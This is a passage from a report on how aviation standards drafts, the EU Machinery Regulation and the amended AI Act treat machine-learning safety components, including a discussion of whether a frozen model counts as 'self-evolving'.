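The drafts are more restrictive than ISO/PAS 8800. The 2025 version applies only to models that developers train on labelled examples and that do not change in service. It also covers functions only up to DAL C, the middle of aviation's five levels, so developers cannot use it if the hazard analysis leads to a stricter level. Recommended Cruise Level, the altitude adviser described earlier, has DAL D and would fall within these limits. A system that tells an aircraft how to avoid a collision would probably need a level stricter than DAL C, so the best-studied learned function in aviation may remain outside the first edition.

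These limits are a blunt response to the third request of 2021, since developers may use some kinds of learning only up to a certain level of risk and may not use others at all. A second edition should cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

The draft also introduces the "machine learning constituent", a package of one or more models and the data processing they need. Everything outside the package stays under the existing aviation standards. For a classifier like the tyre-noise one, the package would include both the feature extraction and the prototype. This boundary is sensible because dangerous errors can arise in either.

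SAE International and EUROCAE describe their approach as performance-based and treat safety in machine learning as synonymous with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". System-level requirements determine the necessary performance and data quality. As in the car industry, the required performance figure has to come from the hazard analysis of the particular function.

### Does "self-evolving" include a frozen model?

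Companies must follow the law, but most standards are voluntary. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for machines sold in the European Union. The *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* changed its date of application from 14 January 2027 to 20 January 2027, but some summaries still give the earlier date.

Manufacturers may assess the conformity of most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an independent third party must assess. Two of these are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with built-in systems that behave this way. For these machines, the third party assesses only the built-in systems.

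The regulation does not apply to ordinary cars, which have their own approval law, so the tyre-noise classifier is outside it. The infrared detector from the beginning of this report, which checks whether a worker is in a certain area of a plant, is a good test case. If the manufacturer trains it on recordings and never changes its parameters after the sale, is its behaviour self-evolving?

The regulation does not give a technical definition of the term. Intertek (2025) argues that it covers frozen networks because it refers to a capability that comes from learning, whenever the learning took place. A frozen network still responds to patterns that nobody programmed, and its mistakes are hard to predict. On this reading, nearly every learned safety component would need a third-party assessment. Intertek sells testing and assurance services, so it would benefit from that result, although this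 does not make the argument wrong.

The wording favours a narrower reading of "self-evolving". If every trained model counted as self-evolving, the term would add nothing to the phrase "using machine learning approaches". The regulation's general principles also require manufacturers to consider hazards from the intended evolution of such behaviour during the machine's life, and a component with fixed parameters has no such evolution.

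There is also a technical reason to treat the two cases differently. If a team tests a frozen model in about 3,000 trials without a failure, the result supports an error rate of 1 in 1,000 for every copy it sells. If a component adjusted itself every night, each version would be in service for only one day, too short to collect 3,000 trials. ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes more generally that a function that keeps improving moves away from the behaviour engineers tested.

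But a frozen model can be just as opaque as one that keeps learning, and opacity is one reason legislators wanted outside assessment. The word "partially" is also open to interpretation. A manufacturer might collect field data and install a retrained model every three months, so that each version is frozen but the product's behaviour evolves over a year.

The narrower reading seems to me to fit the wording better, but the question is unsettled. If a manufacturer relies on that reading and an authority later disagrees, the manufacturer will have sold machines without a required assessment. The dispute may not matter for the worker detector, because a separate list in the regulation includes protective devices that detect people. Manufacturers may assess these devices themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. That would be difficult to claim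 for a learned detector while the standards for learned components are unfinished.

### How the amended AI Act treats safety components

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for high-risk AI, a category that includes safety components of certain products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 8 July and entered into force on 27 July. It also changed the laws on machinery and civil aviation.

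How the AI Act treats a safety component depends on which section of Annex I lists the law for the product that contains it. For products under Section A, the Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly, in addition to the product law. For products under Section B, the product law is the main source of requirements, and most of the Act's obligations do not apply directly.

The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the official reason, which is that applying both laws to the same machine might lead to overlaps. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-safety organisation EUROGIP, explains that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI will instead become part of the Machinery Regulation. The manufacturer of the worker detector will therefore have to follow one main law instead of two.

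The move also makes the dispute about frozen models less important. The original AI Act treated a safety component as high-risk only if the product law required a third-party assessment, so the meaning of "self-evolving" could have determined a manufacturer's duties under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. It now matters mainly for the Machinery Regulation.

Motor vehicles were in Section B from the start. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the Act amends the EU regulations on the approval and general safety of motor vehicles. The amendments require the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Those requirements, which cover matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and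 accuracy, apply to carmakers only through the vehicle rules.

The 2024 definition of a safety component covered parts that perform a safety function and parts whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The tyre-noise classifier is meant to improve performance, so only the second category could apply to it, and only once the engineers loosen the limits on the chassis function. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Omnibus has since narrowed the definition, so the classifier's status is now less certain.

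For now, a carmaker selling the classifier with its ASIL B requirement would need approval for the vehicle under the ordinary type-approval rules. The AI Act would not directly require the carmaker to produce an assurance case, publish an error rate or have an outsider examine the training data.
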